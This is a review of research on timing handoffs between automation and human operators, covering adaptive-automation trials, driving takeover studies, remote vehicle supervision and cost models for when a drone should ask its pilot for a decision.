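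Local aiding depends on the time left to act, which at sea is usually expressed as range. In an invented example, a hostile missile approaches at 300 metres per second, the ship's weapon can't hit anything closer than two kilometres, and the crew needs 15 seconds to decide and act. The missile covers 4.5 kilometres in that time, so a warning has to reach the crew by the time the missile is 6.5 kilometres away. De Greef and Arciszewski give the examples of a missile that the crew has not engaged by a certain distance and a track still unidentified at the "identification safety range".

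The two kinds of help correspond to the two halves of the deferral problem. Global aiding depends on how busy the person is, while local aiding supplies the deadline that McFarlane's software lacked. In the Dutch design, though, the machine acts when the deadline comes. A drone that may not release a weapon on its own can only carry out its fallback behaviour at that point, so its deadline trigger would have to prompt the pilot earlier, while she can still answer.

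### Building the overload trigger

De Greef and Arciszewski started with the operator's response times as the trigger for global aiding. The workstation flags a track when new evidence conflicts with the operator's view, then measures how long the operator takes to acknowledge the flag. They tried this on recordings of Dutch warfare officers. One officer averaged 32.9 seconds over three scenarios, with a standard error of three seconds, so the machine would step in when a response took longer than 35.9 seconds.

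In one scenario with 21 signals, the officer was slower than the band around the average seven times and faster twelve times, so only two responses fell inside it. The band probably missed so many responses because it used the standard error, which measures the precision of the estimated average and shrinks as data accumulate. Single responses vary far more than that, so the trigger would go off often, and more often as the system collected more data on the officer.

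The signals were also sparse. They came about every 70 seconds on average, but in bursts, and the trigger would have had no data during one gap of more than seven minutes. It also could not fire until a response had taken more than 35.9 seconds, which is nearly all the time available in the opening case. De Greef and Arciszewski concluded that response times might work occasionally but needed support from other information.

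They therefore added a model of the workload that the situation imposes, based on the share of time the operator is occupied, the difficulty of the thinking, and the number of switches between tasks. The model estimates time occupied and task switches from the number of tracks, and difficulty from the number of unknown, suspect or hostile tracks. When 18 students worked through scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 tracks, they rated their workload significantly higher with each increase.

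The Dutch researchers also proposed that the machine forecast workload by extending each track along its present course and counting how many would enter the operator's sector in the next few minutes. This proposal is the part of their work most relevant to deferring handoffs, because it estimates when a person will be busy rather than detecting that they already are. It assumes that the tracks hold their course, which attacking aircraft seldom do for long.

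### The trial with naval officers

In the main trial, four warfare officers and four of their assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy used a workstation with four touch screens and a simulated ship. They had several years of operational experience and received a day of instruction and practice. They had to defend the ship, identify everything around it, set its course and direct a helicopter. Each scenario took about 20 minutes. Two involved fairly traditional air and surface warfare, and two involved operations against smugglers in which a terrorist attack was possible.

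De Greef and Arciszewski report that performance under high workload was clearly better with adaptive automation than without it, but the officers' ratings of workload and trust did not differ. The triggers relied mainly on performance and less on the model. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports efficiency gains of 60% overall and 65% in the more complicated scenarios, with no negative side effects.

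Those are large gains from professionals doing something close to their real work, and defending a ship is closer to a weapons engagement than any task in the previous section. But the study had only eight participants and compared adaptive help with no adaptive help. The gain may have come from having a machine share the work, regardless of timing. Isolating the value of the trigger would require a group that received the same amount of help at fixed or random times.

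In the runs without adaptive help, the officers responded more slowly and left more tracks waiting to be identified in the smuggling scenarios than in the traditional ones, yet they rated their workload about the same. De Greef and Arciszewski think they kept their effort comfortable by watching a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk. One participant admitted that he should have given the maximum rating for much of the time, since he had not got all the work done. Software that relied on such ratings, or perhaps on signs of strain, would have classed these officers as able to take on more work.

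A performance trigger could also misclassify sensible prioritizing as overload. Warfare officers left more signals unanswered than their assistants did, mainly in the harder scenarios. But officers are trained to concentrate on the difficult cases and leave the easy ones to the assistant, who was absent in the trial. A trigger could similarly misclassify a pilot who ignores a drone because a missile matters more.

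### Help that depends on what the operator notices

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) included the missing comparison in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*. Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 supervised an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle in simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They had to identify 20 targets from the aircraft, deal with seven stops by the ground vehicle, answer radio messages addressed to their call sign, and press a key whenever an icon moved on the map.

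Halfway through the mission, after four of the eight moves, the software counted how many the participant had noticed. If the participant had noticed fewer than half, an automatic system took over identifying targets. In a "static" condition, the same system turned on at the same moment for everyone, and in a manual condition it stayed off. Each participant flew each condition four times, twice with an easy radio task and twice with a hard one.

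| Measure (for the second half, except workload) | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Rated workload for the whole mission (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Adaptive help had a significant advantage over static help for icon moves and workload, but not for the questions. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the advantage to giving help only to those who need it, when they need it.

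That explanation is hard to reconcile with the reported results. The adaptive help came on in every mission with the hard radio task and stayed off in only four missions with the easy one. In the other 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, participants got the same help at the same moment as in the static condition. Even if accuracy in the four missions without help had risen from zero to perfect, the average would have risen by only about six percentage points, and the gap was 15. Most of the gap must have another cause, perhaps chance or a difference between the conditions that the paper does not describe. The experiment gives good evidence that taking over a task helps a busy operator, but much weaker evidence that the trigger mattered.

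The trigger was also imprecise. If detections are independent, a participant who notices half of all changes on average will notice at most one of four about 31% of the time, and will then get help because of bad luck. More observations would reduce such errors but delay the help, which already came only after two and a half minutes.

An earlier experiment in the same paper is more relevant to handbacks. When the ground vehicle reached an obstacle or an area of interest, it stopped, flashed its status bar and waited for the operator's instructions. This is a takeover request with a safe fallback. Another 16 participants noticed only 13.3% of icon moves that coincided with such a request, compared with 35.2% of those made while they were identifying targets. Some of the drop may come from the flash itself, since people often miss a change that coincides with another visual event, but missing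 a second missile would be just as dangerous for a pilot whatever the cause.

### Messages held back on a physiological trigger

Software can also use its estimate of workload to delay messages. The US defence research agency DARPA pursued this in its Augmented Cognition programme, which aimed to build systems that sense an operator's mental state and adapt to it. A 2012 paper by Dorneich and colleagues, *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*, describes an outdoor test of a wearable system from the programme, designed for soldiers on foot. The system estimated workload from brain and heart sensors, then used that estimate and each message's priority to determine whether to interrupt.

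When participants were overloaded, they did better at their main task if the system managed the interruptions, but they knew less about what was happening in their other tasks. This drawback could not have shown up in McFarlane's matches, because no match contained anything the player needed later.

Holding back low-priority messages during an evasion could slow a drone's handback to the pilot. The drone's routine reports, such as that it has lost a sensor or that a second aircraft is approaching its target, look like the kind of message the software should hold back. If the drone then needs a decision, the pilot has missed the reports that would have explained the question, and she needs longer to understand it.

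### Consent and display in the 2026 Army study

A transfer can be voluntary, requiring the person's consent, or forced, with the system carrying it out alone. Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment used forced transfers. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, compared the two types in a study of 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours.

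Aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. They turned off warning lights, retuned radios on request, used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, and kept two fuel tanks near a set level. The software looked up their workload in a model with a score for each of 192 task combinations, rather than measuring it. It could forecast the score five seconds ahead because it had the scenario's script, which would not be available in combat.

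When the score rose above a red line, the software picked the task whose removal was expected to relieve the aviator most. When it fell below a green line, a task was due to return to the aviator. In the voluntary conditions, a switch changed colour to suggest the transfer, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In the forced conditions, transfers happened automatically, and the aviator could neither start nor stop them. The automation was deliberately imperfect, scoring about 80% on most tasks, so handing everything over was not always wise.

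Vogl and colleagues also varied the display. The transparent display had an extra panel that showed the workload score and the two lines and gave the aviator some control over the rules, while the opaque display showed only the switches. Each aviator spent ten minutes in each of the four combinations.

The researchers ran one analysis for workload, one for situation awareness and one for trust, each combining many measures. In the table, *p* is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and η² is the share of the variation that the effect accounts for.

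| Combined measure | Display | Voluntary or forced | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | *p* = .002, η² = .35 | *p* = .205, η² = .07 | *p* = .006, η² = .29 |
| Situation awareness | *p* = .005, η² = .29 | *p* < .001, η² = .58 | *p* = .012, η² = .24 |
| Trust | *p* = .098, η² = .11 | *p* = .002, η² = .34 | *p* = .131, η² = .10 |

Vogl and colleagues report that the transparent display increased workload and reduced situation awareness, and that voluntary handoffs improved awareness and trust. The effects of display and handoff type also depended on each other. They rank the opaque display with voluntary handoffs best overall and the transparent display with forced handoffs worst. In part of their account, workload is an exception, since the transparent display raised it most when aviators also had to decide about each transfer. For operations, they recommend opaque displays, voluntary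 handoffs and explanations on demand, with forced transfers only in emergencies.

The averages for the four conditions support only some of this. The study reversed the sign of its performance scores so that higher always meant more workload. With the signs restored, higher is better in every row here:

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
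|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |

The displays differed significantly on only two individual workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning lights, and the aviators' own workload ratings hardly differed. In the table, the averages for those two measures and for projection are better with the transparent display, but the text reports the opposite for all three. Either the table or the interpretation must have a sign wrong, and until this is resolved, the advice to hide the automation's reasoning from busy pilots has little support.

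The evidence for consent is stronger. Comprehension was better with voluntary handoffs under both displays, and so was the radio score. With voluntary handoffs, aviators also spent less time checking the fuel task while it was automated, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as trust. Perception, however, was better with forced handoffs. Some of the comprehension advantage may also reflect aviators' memory of their own choices rather than a better grasp of the situation. One of the sample questions asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and a person who had flipped the switches would remember that better.

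Every condition used the same red and green lines, so the study varied consent and display but not the moment of transfer. Voluntary handoffs let the aviators wait before accepting, much as McFarlane's players could with a match, but Vogl and colleagues did not compare early acceptances with late ones. The aviators were also not under fire. A pilot with a missile 20 seconds away may not see a switch change colour, in which case a transfer that needs her consent won't take place.

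Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggested a division that allows for this. The system would ask permission, or announce that it will act unless overruled, but would carry out certain tactical or safety responses without permission. That seems reasonable when the machine is taking over work, but the operator's silence can't count as consent to take work back.

### Work that stays with the machine

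These studies provide much more evidence about when a machine should take work than about when it should return it. In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, the target recognition stayed on until the mission ended. The Dutch researchers wanted help to decrease in quiet periods, but they designed their scenarios to keep the officers busy. Vogl and colleagues did return tasks, but always by the same rule. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Hilburn and colleagues in which military air traffic controllers had a decision aid either all the time or only in heavy traffic. The controllers' pupils and heart rates indicated less workload when they had the aid only in heavy traffic. This result favours turning the aid on and off with the traffic, but it does not show how soon after a peak to turn it off.

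Returning a task to a person is a different problem from taking it away, because the person has to catch up with the task first. Workload below a set threshold is therefore not enough to justify the return. The pilot in the opening case needs 15 seconds to catch up and answer. A five-second forecast can show that she is free now, but not that she will stay free long enough to finish.

### Switching back and forth

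A system that returns tasks by a simple threshold can also start to oscillate. Take a red line at 60 and a green line at 40, and suppose the pilot's workload reaches 62. The software removes a task worth 25, which brings her down to 37. That is below the green line, so the task goes back, her workload returns to 62, and the software removes the task again. (The numbers are invented.) If *L* is the workload at the time of the takeover, *G* the green line and *w* the workload of the task, this happens whenever

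*L* − *w* < *G*.

Removing whichever task should relieve the pilot most makes this cycling more likely, because that rule favours a large *w*. Vogl and colleagues used the rule but do not report how often tasks changed hands, so it is unclear whether their aviators experienced cycling. Real cycles would probably be worse than calculated, because the pilot has to catch up each time a task returns, and that extra work could push them over the red line even when the task alone would not.

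Designers can move the lines further apart, average the workload over a longer period, or make the machine keep a task for a minimum time. All of these slow the system down. If the green line is low, the pilot may not get her radio back until long after the danger has passed, and the longer she waits, the more she loses track of the task. A system that averages over a long period reacts late to a sudden attack. A better rule would be to add the workload of the task and of catching up on it to the forecast, and hand the task back only if the total stays below the red line for as long as the pilot needs to settle in. In the example, 37 plus 25 fails this test immediately, so the machine would keep the task.

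A system that never oscillates can still be hard to use if its users can't predict it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite a warning by Billings and Woods that adaptive systems may be unpredictable to their users, and add that automation meant to reduce workload might then increase it. A pilot who is unsure whether she or the machine has the radio must check, and she will check most often when things are changing fastest. Letting her decide when to take control back removes the uncertainty but adds a task. If the machine could keep the radio indefinitely, she might take it back whenever she liked, and the extra task would be small. She can't put off the drone's question in the same way, because its deadline runs whether or not she has accepted it.

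## Experiments on handing a running task back to a person

The 15 seconds the pilot needs to catch up and answer the drone is an invented figure. Experiments in which a machine hands a running task back to a person show what the real figure depends on. Most used driving simulators, but an early one came from military aviation.

### The automation deficit

*Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits* (Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez, 1992) uses the term "automation deficit" for the drop in performance just after a person resumes a task that a machine has been doing. The person may respond more slowly or less accurately, or feel stressed or not in control. Some earlier researchers had found this drop in manual control tasks, and others had not. Ballas and colleagues wanted to know whether a better display would reduce the deficit.

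Twenty members of the laboratory's staff, two of them licensed pilots, did two tasks side by side on one screen. In one they used a joystick to keep a gunsight on an enemy aircraft, and in the other they assessed the targets around their own aircraft. The enemy aircraft alternated between moderate and fast movement. The machine took over the assessment task whenever the enemy aircraft sped up and returned it to the participant whenever the aircraft slowed down.

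Red and blue targets were easy to assess because the participant only had to confirm that a red one was hostile or a blue one neutral. Participants had to classify amber targets from their behaviour. For example, a fighter was hostile if it held a constant bearing and neutral if it was bearing away. A person can confirm a red symbol at a glance, but has to watch an amber fighter for a while to see whether its bearing is changing. The drone's question about two merged tracks also requires the person to watch for a while.

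Ballas and colleagues compared response times in the first few seconds after each time the task was handed back with response times a minute later. Participants saw either a moving radar picture or a table of numbers and answered on either a touchscreen or a keypad, with five people in each of the four combinations. A theory of interface design predicted that people would recover fastest with the radar picture and touch, because they would have less to translate between what they saw and what they wanted to do. The results supported this, but touch also had some adverse effects on the other manual task. A designer who makes the drone's question easier to answer should therefore check how answering it affects the pilot's flying.

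The machine returned the assessment task only when the gunsight task had become easier, which is roughly the timing that designers of adaptive automation aim for. Participants still had to catch up. The measure may understate this deficit, since any participants who had still not recovered after a minute would make it look smaller.

### Takeover time and time budget in cars

Carmakers face a similar problem with conditional automation, in which the car drives itself and the driver may watch a film but must take over on request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such handbacks. It defines takeover time as the time from the takeover request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually take to be turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10%.

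Takeover times vary widely. Among 1,143 takeovers in the cars of four manufacturers, the average for each manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 520 cases from earlier studies, many of them in simulators, and found averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. Drivers in the four manufacturers' cars were faster, perhaps because they were test drivers who were already watching the road. Some drivers also respond much more slowly than average, so a time budget based on the average gives them too little time.

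Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers travelling at 120 km/h a time budget of either five or seven seconds. Liang and colleagues report that drivers took over in an average of 2.10 seconds with the shorter budget and 2.89 with the longer. Drivers with the longer budget used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds before their first input, which left 1.2 more for the manoeuvre. Gold and colleagues recommended at least seven seconds, although drivers still had poor situation awareness with that budget.

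Other experiments in the review show a similar pattern, with exceptions. The first row here is Gold and colleagues' experiment.

| Speed (km/h) | Time budgets tested (s) | Average takeover time with each (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 |
| 110 | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 |
| 97 | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 |
| 72 | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 |
| 64 | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 |
| 60 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 |

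People tend to take longer to respond when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis found this too, and drivers in the studies it covered generally performed better after the takeover when they had more time. A fast response to a late request is therefore weak evidence that the person needed no more time. An experiment with a short time budget measures how long people take to act, which may be much less than *r*, the time the pilot needs to understand the drone's situation.

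### How much spare time to allow

Liang and colleagues propose that a car should set the time budget for each handback by adding two quantities:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

The buffer covers errors in the prediction and spares the driver from rushing. Its size was estimated from ten experiments by subtracting the takeover time from the time budget recommended in each. The takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, so most of a good time budget comes after the driver's first response.

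The six-second figure depends partly on which budgets researchers chose to test. Nine experiments in the review's table compared several budgets, and six of those recommended the longest one they tested, so a longer one might have been better. One recommendation of 15 seconds also raises the average buffer, which is 5.3 seconds without it. Li and colleagues directly tested buffers of three to six seconds and found that four seconds was the shortest that kept the collision rate within a preset limit.

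Another problem with the formula is that takeover time depends on the budget. Suppose a designer takes the 2.10 seconds from Gold and colleagues' five-second trials, adds a four-second buffer and gives drivers 6.1 seconds. If takeover time rises steadily between the two budgets Gold and colleagues tested, drivers will use about 2.5 seconds and have 3.6 left instead of four. The error is small here, but whenever a longer budget makes people slower to take over, it shortens the buffer. Liang and colleagues accept that the best buffer may change with takeover time and want experiments that vary both.

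A system that adjusts the budget must also predict how long the particular driver will take. The review is inconsistent about how close such prediction is to practical use. Its text describes gaze signals as ready for deployment, but its table classes them as "emerging". It treats physiological signals only as an optional addition.

In the opening case, the request can wait until the 25th second if there is no buffer. A five-second buffer moves that deadline to the 20th second, when the missile hits or misses. If the evasion lasts any longer than expected, the software has to interrupt it or use up the buffer.

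### First response and recovered control

Takeover time is measured until the driver takes control, though some researchers stop measuring earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues report that this physical readiness takes about the same time in different situations, possibly because it is largely reflexive. It therefore indicates little about whether the driver has understood the situation.

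*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) reviews how conversational assistants might change these handbacks. It divides a driver's readiness into attention to the road, understanding of the scene, intention to step in and ability to control the car. These develop at different rates, so a driver may look up and say she is ready before she knows which lane is blocked.

Speeding up a driver's first response can make the rest of the takeover worse. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, cite research in which seat vibrations shortened drivers' reaction times but involved a trade-off with steering stability. Judging the manoeuvre by its result can also mislead. In a later study, Gold and colleagues treated a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, but Radlmayr and colleagues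 pointed out that drivers often achieve this by braking abruptly.

This distinction matters even more for the pilot. A driver who steers too far at first can usually correct it, but the pilot's first input may be approval to fire, which she may be unable to take back once the weapon has launched. The pilot has to understand the situation before she responds, so the two or three seconds a driver needs to touch the controls are a poor guide to how long she will take.

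### What driving cannot show about an armed engagement

The driver's other task in these experiments was usually something like a film or a phone call. Körber and colleagues (2016), whose takeover times Liang and colleagues list, compared drivers on the phone with drivers who had no other task, and varied the traffic from at most 10 vehicles per kilometre of lane to at least 20. Without a call, the denser traffic lengthened takeover time by about a second, from 2.58 to 3.52 seconds for younger drivers and from 2.41 to 3.41 seconds for older ones. The phone call added only about 0.15 seconds on average across the six combinations of age group and traffic level.

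In that experiment, the state of the returning task affected the delay far more than the task it interrupted did. Software that measured only the pilot's workload would therefore miss an important part of the delay. Even if the pilot were equally busy in both cases, a drone whose tracks had merged in a crowded sky would need a longer time budget than one following a lone aircraft.

Driving researchers can reasonably judge a takeover by the driving alone, because a driver can abandon a conversation or a film with little harm. A pilot evading a missile can't abandon the evasion to answer a drone, so both the evasion and the answer matter. An experiment that measured only how well the pilot answered would miss the most serious harm a badly timed request can do, which is to disrupt the evasion.

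A driver also takes over a familiar task and can see the road through the windscreen, whereas the pilot has to reconstruct the drone's surroundings from a display. A car can slow down to give the driver more time, and the roadworks ahead stay where they are. A drone that slows down or breaks off may lose its shot, and the hostile pilot may turn specifically to spoil it. Driving experiments therefore support the general finding that people need time after their first response, but the specific times they measured don't apply to drone pilots.

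### Early requests and advance warnings

Some handbacks are predictable. If a car travelling at 120 km/h has data on roadworks a kilometre ahead, it has 30 seconds before it reaches them. If the driver needs nine seconds, roughly the sum of the review's average takeover time and buffer, the car could wait up to 21 seconds for a scene in the film to end. An obstacle that appears 200 metres ahead leaves only six seconds, so the car has to hand back control immediately.

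The experiments on desk work give a reason to use those 21 seconds to find a breakpoint. The takeover times that Liang and colleagues tabulate do not show how much this would help drivers, because the comparisons vary the driver's age, the other task, the traffic and the type of signal, but do not separate requests at a breakpoint from requests in the middle of a step.

They also don't cleanly compare sudden and unhurried takeovers. When Li and colleagues (2018) asked drivers who were reading to take over without urgency, younger drivers took 3.61 seconds and older ones 4.33, longer than in most of the urgent cases in the table. But these were different experiments, and a driver who has plenty of time may finish the sentence first, so slower responses in such conditions aren't evidence of a worse takeover.

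Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which the outcome improves as the driver's time budget for taking over grows, then peaks and gradually declines. They sketched the curve from their reading of the literature and did not fit it to data. They place the decline mainly in comfort and efficiency, since safety stays high for longer. Huang and Pitts also raised a safety risk, that a driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Preferences also differ. Wan and Wu tested budgets from three to 60 seconds and judged ten acceptable, while the older drivers in Yin and Pan's study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

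A system can split a takeover request into a warning and a later handback. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which two-stage warnings improved situation awareness during takeovers and reduced stress compared with a single alert. The drone could warn the pilot that two tracks are converging and that it may need a decision soon. If the warning came before the missile launch, she would have time to look at the tracks or tell the drone to break off if they merged. But tracks often converge and separate again without trouble, so she would learn to ignore the warnings if the drone announced every case.

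Better information before a takeover doesn't always improve understanding. Feng notes that drivers can rate the information in a takeover request more highly without showing better situation awareness on an objective test. In a test-track experiment, conversation with an assistant changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but the reported analysis left open whether they took over any better. Conversation also uses some of the time it is meant to save. Feng argues that a question to the driver is worthwhile only if the answer improves the driving decision enough to justify the attention and time it takes. Very few questions would meet that standard in the middle of an evasion, and asking the pilot whether she is ready is unlikely to meet it.

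### Displays that show what changed

Even when nobody can choose when an interruption happens, designers can try to shorten the recovery. Wan developed a display for this purpose in an MIT master's thesis, *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* (2007). Scott, Wan and colleagues tested it on people who commanded a simulated team of drone operators in *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (2008).

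Scott had already tried a replay display in 2006 with Cummings and others. One version let the supervisor of several drones click on a past event and see the map as it was then. Another replayed a period as a sped-up film. Replay helped people recover, particularly when they had missed complicated changes, and clicking on events helped more than the film. That makes sense if people mainly want to know which events need action, because with a film they have to watch everything else too.

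The 2008 version was a timeline on a tablet. It marked attacks on a convoy, lost drones, changes in communication links, and planned strikes that would come too late to protect the convoy. For most of these events, touching the mark showed the details on a large wall map for five seconds.

Twelve people aged 18 to 23 took part, six of them students in an officer training programme. Only some had the timeline. During a mission of 15 to 20 minutes, the experimenters took each participant out of the room three times to do paper puzzles for a minute. When participants returned, they had to find out what had happened and deal with it. Technical problems spoiled the data from the third interruption.

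The timeline made no significant difference to recovery time, decision quality or the safety of the convoy. There was a trend towards better decisions, mostly among participants without military training who faced complicated choices. But officer trainees with the timeline took on average 25 seconds longer to recover than those without it, while the difference for the other participants was 1.25 seconds. A 25-second delay would exceed the whole time budget of the pilot who has waited out the missile.

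That figure calls for caution because a 25-second gap within a group of six would by itself produce a standard deviation of at least nine seconds, and Scott and colleagues report 6.6 for the trainees. One of the two numbers probably refers to something else. The computer logs also show that only two people touched the timeline. Scott and colleagues suggest that the trainees may have studied it without doing so, which is possible but hard to check.

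Most participants relied on memory instead. Five compared the map with what they remembered, and another six did the same but also noted the time when they left so they could look for newer messages when they came back. Participants also disliked looking back and forth between the tablet and the wall. Scott and colleagues planned to move the timeline onto the large displays, where people were already looking. A pilot would likewise object to a catch-up display that took her eyes away from the threat.

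After a minute away, participants without military training took an average of 13.4 seconds to make their first relevant action, and the officer trainees took 20.4. These were students with about 25 minutes of practice, and they returned to a whole mission rather than a single question. Still, their times make the invented 15 seconds for the pilot look more realistic than a driver's two or three seconds do.

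### Remote operators with several vehicles

A person who supervises vehicles remotely is closer to the fighter pilot with her drones than a driver is. Wang and colleagues compared how well people monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone, one at a time. Eighteen participants watched four camera views while up to three other vehicles approached at 15 metres per second from about 50 metres away. In some trials they also wore a vest that vibrated to show where the danger was, and in others they had only the vest, with the screens off.

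Participants reported lower situation awareness and higher workload with the drone than with the car. The drone task contained more to watch, because hazards could come from 14 positions on three levels, compared with eight positions on one level for the car. The result therefore need not mean that aircraft are inherently harder to supervise. An operator who switched from the car to the drone would still feel the difference, so a handback from the drone might need a longer time budget.

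The vest improved reported awareness without increasing workload, even when the screens were dark. This is partly to be expected, because the vest gave people positions that they otherwise had to find in four camera views. Participants rated their own awareness, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such ratings reflected confidence more than accurate knowledge. The participants only watched and reported, so the experiment can't show whether someone wearing the vest would take over more successfully.

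Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested requests for action, up to four at once. Twenty-three people with no experience of remote operation guided automated cars through motorway roadworks. Each car approached at about 120 km/h with a path planned for the next 200 metres, or six seconds at that speed. If the operator gave it no further path, it stopped and held up the traffic behind it. The operator had two minutes to get every car through.

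Participants guided the car by drawing a path with the mouse, placing a series of points for it to follow, or choosing one of several paths it suggested. With all three methods, the car controlled its own speed and avoided collisions.

| Requests at once | Rated task load (0 to 20) | Average lane deviation, adjusted for progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 100 |
| 2 | 7.77 | 117 |
| 3 | 8.85 | 134 |
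| 4 | 9.54 | 125 |

Task load rose most between one request and two. Steering became less accurate at first but was no worse with four cars than with three. But missed requests and the waiting time of stopped cars kept increasing. Participants apparently guided the car they were handling about as carefully as before and left the others waiting. Measuring only how well they handled each request they answered would therefore have missed most of the overload.

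Choosing a suggested path gave a task load of 6.06, compared with 9.74 for drawing one, and left cars waiting for the least time at every number of requests. With drawn paths, missed requests rose sharply when four cars needed help. A drone could show the pilot the two candidate tracks with the evidence for each, so that she chooses between them instead of investigating from the beginning. She would answer faster, but she might also be tempted to pick the more likely track without checking it, which is a more serious mistake when using a weapon than when choosing a lane.

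Colley and colleagues found in pilot tests that four requests were already highly demanding, even though ordinary cars can wait at a standstill. All the requests in a trial arrived at once and had the same two-minute limit, so the experiment cannot show how much spreading them out would benefit an operator, or which vehicle she should help first when some cannot wait. One participant suggested a mode that would automatically switch the main view to the most urgent case after a short warning.

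## Mathematical models for timing requests to an operator

The inequality from the opening case gives the latest moment at which a request can still work, but not which earlier moment is best. To find that, a designer has to quantify the harm of interrupting the pilot and of making the drone wait. Researchers have built models that do this for email, delivery robots and office software, but most apply only partly to a cockpit.

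### Weighing interruption against delay

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a paper first published in 1999, considered when a computer should announce a new email. The harm depends on what the user is doing, which the computer can only infer. They define the expected cost of alerting as

ECA = Σⱼ *C*ᵃ(*A*, *F*ⱼ) × *p*(*F*ⱼ | *E*ᵃ).

Here *A* is the kind of alert, such as a sound or a box on the screen, and *F*ⱼ is a possible state of the user's attention, such as focused writing or casual conversation. *C*ᵃ(*A*, *F*ⱼ) is the cost of that alert in that state. *E*ᵃ is the evidence about the user's attention, including the user's calendar, keystrokes and office sounds, and *p*(*F*ⱼ | *E*ᵃ) is the probability of the state given that evidence. The sum runs over all the states.

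The expected cost of reading the message late is

ECDR = (*t* − *t*₀) × Σᵢ *C*ᵈ(*H*ᵢ) × *p*(*H*ᵢ | *E*ᵈ),

where the message arrives at *t*₀ and the user reads it at *t*. *H*ᵢ is a class of urgency, *C*ᵈ(*H*ᵢ) is the loss per unit of time for messages in that class, and *E*ᵈ is the evidence in the message itself.

Even without an alert, the user will check for messages eventually. The value of alerting now is the delay cost that it saves compared with waiting for that check, and the computer should alert when this value exceeds ECA. Suppose a message has a 25% chance of losing 2 units a minute and otherwise loses nothing, and the user would next look in ten minutes. An alert saves 5 units on average. If there is a 60% chance that the user is in focused work, where an alert costs 6, and a 40% chance of idle browsing, where it costs 1, the expected cost is 4. The alert is worth sending. (These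 figures are invented.)

A steady loss per minute suits email better than it suits the pilot, who loses little until the deadline and then a great deal at once. Horvitz and colleagues treat the steady rate as a simplification. Their general version compares the best result available from acting now with the best available from acting later, and Horvitz had already applied it with other colleagues to emergency medicine and to time-critical aerospace work. For a handback with a deadline, a simple form is

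cost(*t*) = *I*(*t*) + *M* × *P*(*t* + *r* + *a* > *T*).

*I*(*t*) is the expected loss from interrupting the pilot at time *t*, and *M* is the loss from missing the deadline *T*. As before, *r* is the time she needs to understand the drone's situation, and *a* is the time she needs to decide and act. *P* is the probability that she finishes after *T*. Waiting lowers *I*(*t*) if her own engagement ends in the meantime, but it raises *P*.

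### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. At 0 seconds, a drone forecasts a 40% chance that it will need a decision from its pilot by 90 seconds. At 30 seconds, it will be clear whether the drone needs the decision. The pilot is free now, but she starts an engagement of her own at 20 seconds. Its end time is normally distributed, with a mean of 65 seconds and a standard deviation of 10 seconds.

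The operator takes 15 seconds to make the decision when she is free and 35 seconds during the engagement. An early request carries a penalty of 1, whether or not the drone turns out to need the answer. The penalty is 10 for interrupting the engagement and 30 for missing the deadline.

A request has to reach the operator by 75 seconds if she is free and by 55 seconds if she is still engaged. If the drone waits for the engagement to end, there is a 15.9% chance that the engagement lasts beyond 75 seconds and the drone misses the deadline.

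| Plan | Calculation | Expected cost at 0 s |
|---|---|---|
| Ask at 0 s | 1 | 1 |
| Ask at 40 s if the drone needs a decision | 0.4 × 10 | 4 |
| If it needs one, wait until the engagement ends | 0.4 × 0.159 × 30 | 1.9 |
| If it needs one, wait until 55 s and interrupt only if she is still engaged | 0.4 × 0.841 × 10 | 3.4 |

Asking at once has the lowest expected penalty, even though the drone will probably never use the answer. This result depends on the forecast, because the expected penalty for waiting is about 4.8 times the probability that the drone will need a decision. If that probability is below about 21%, the drone should wait.

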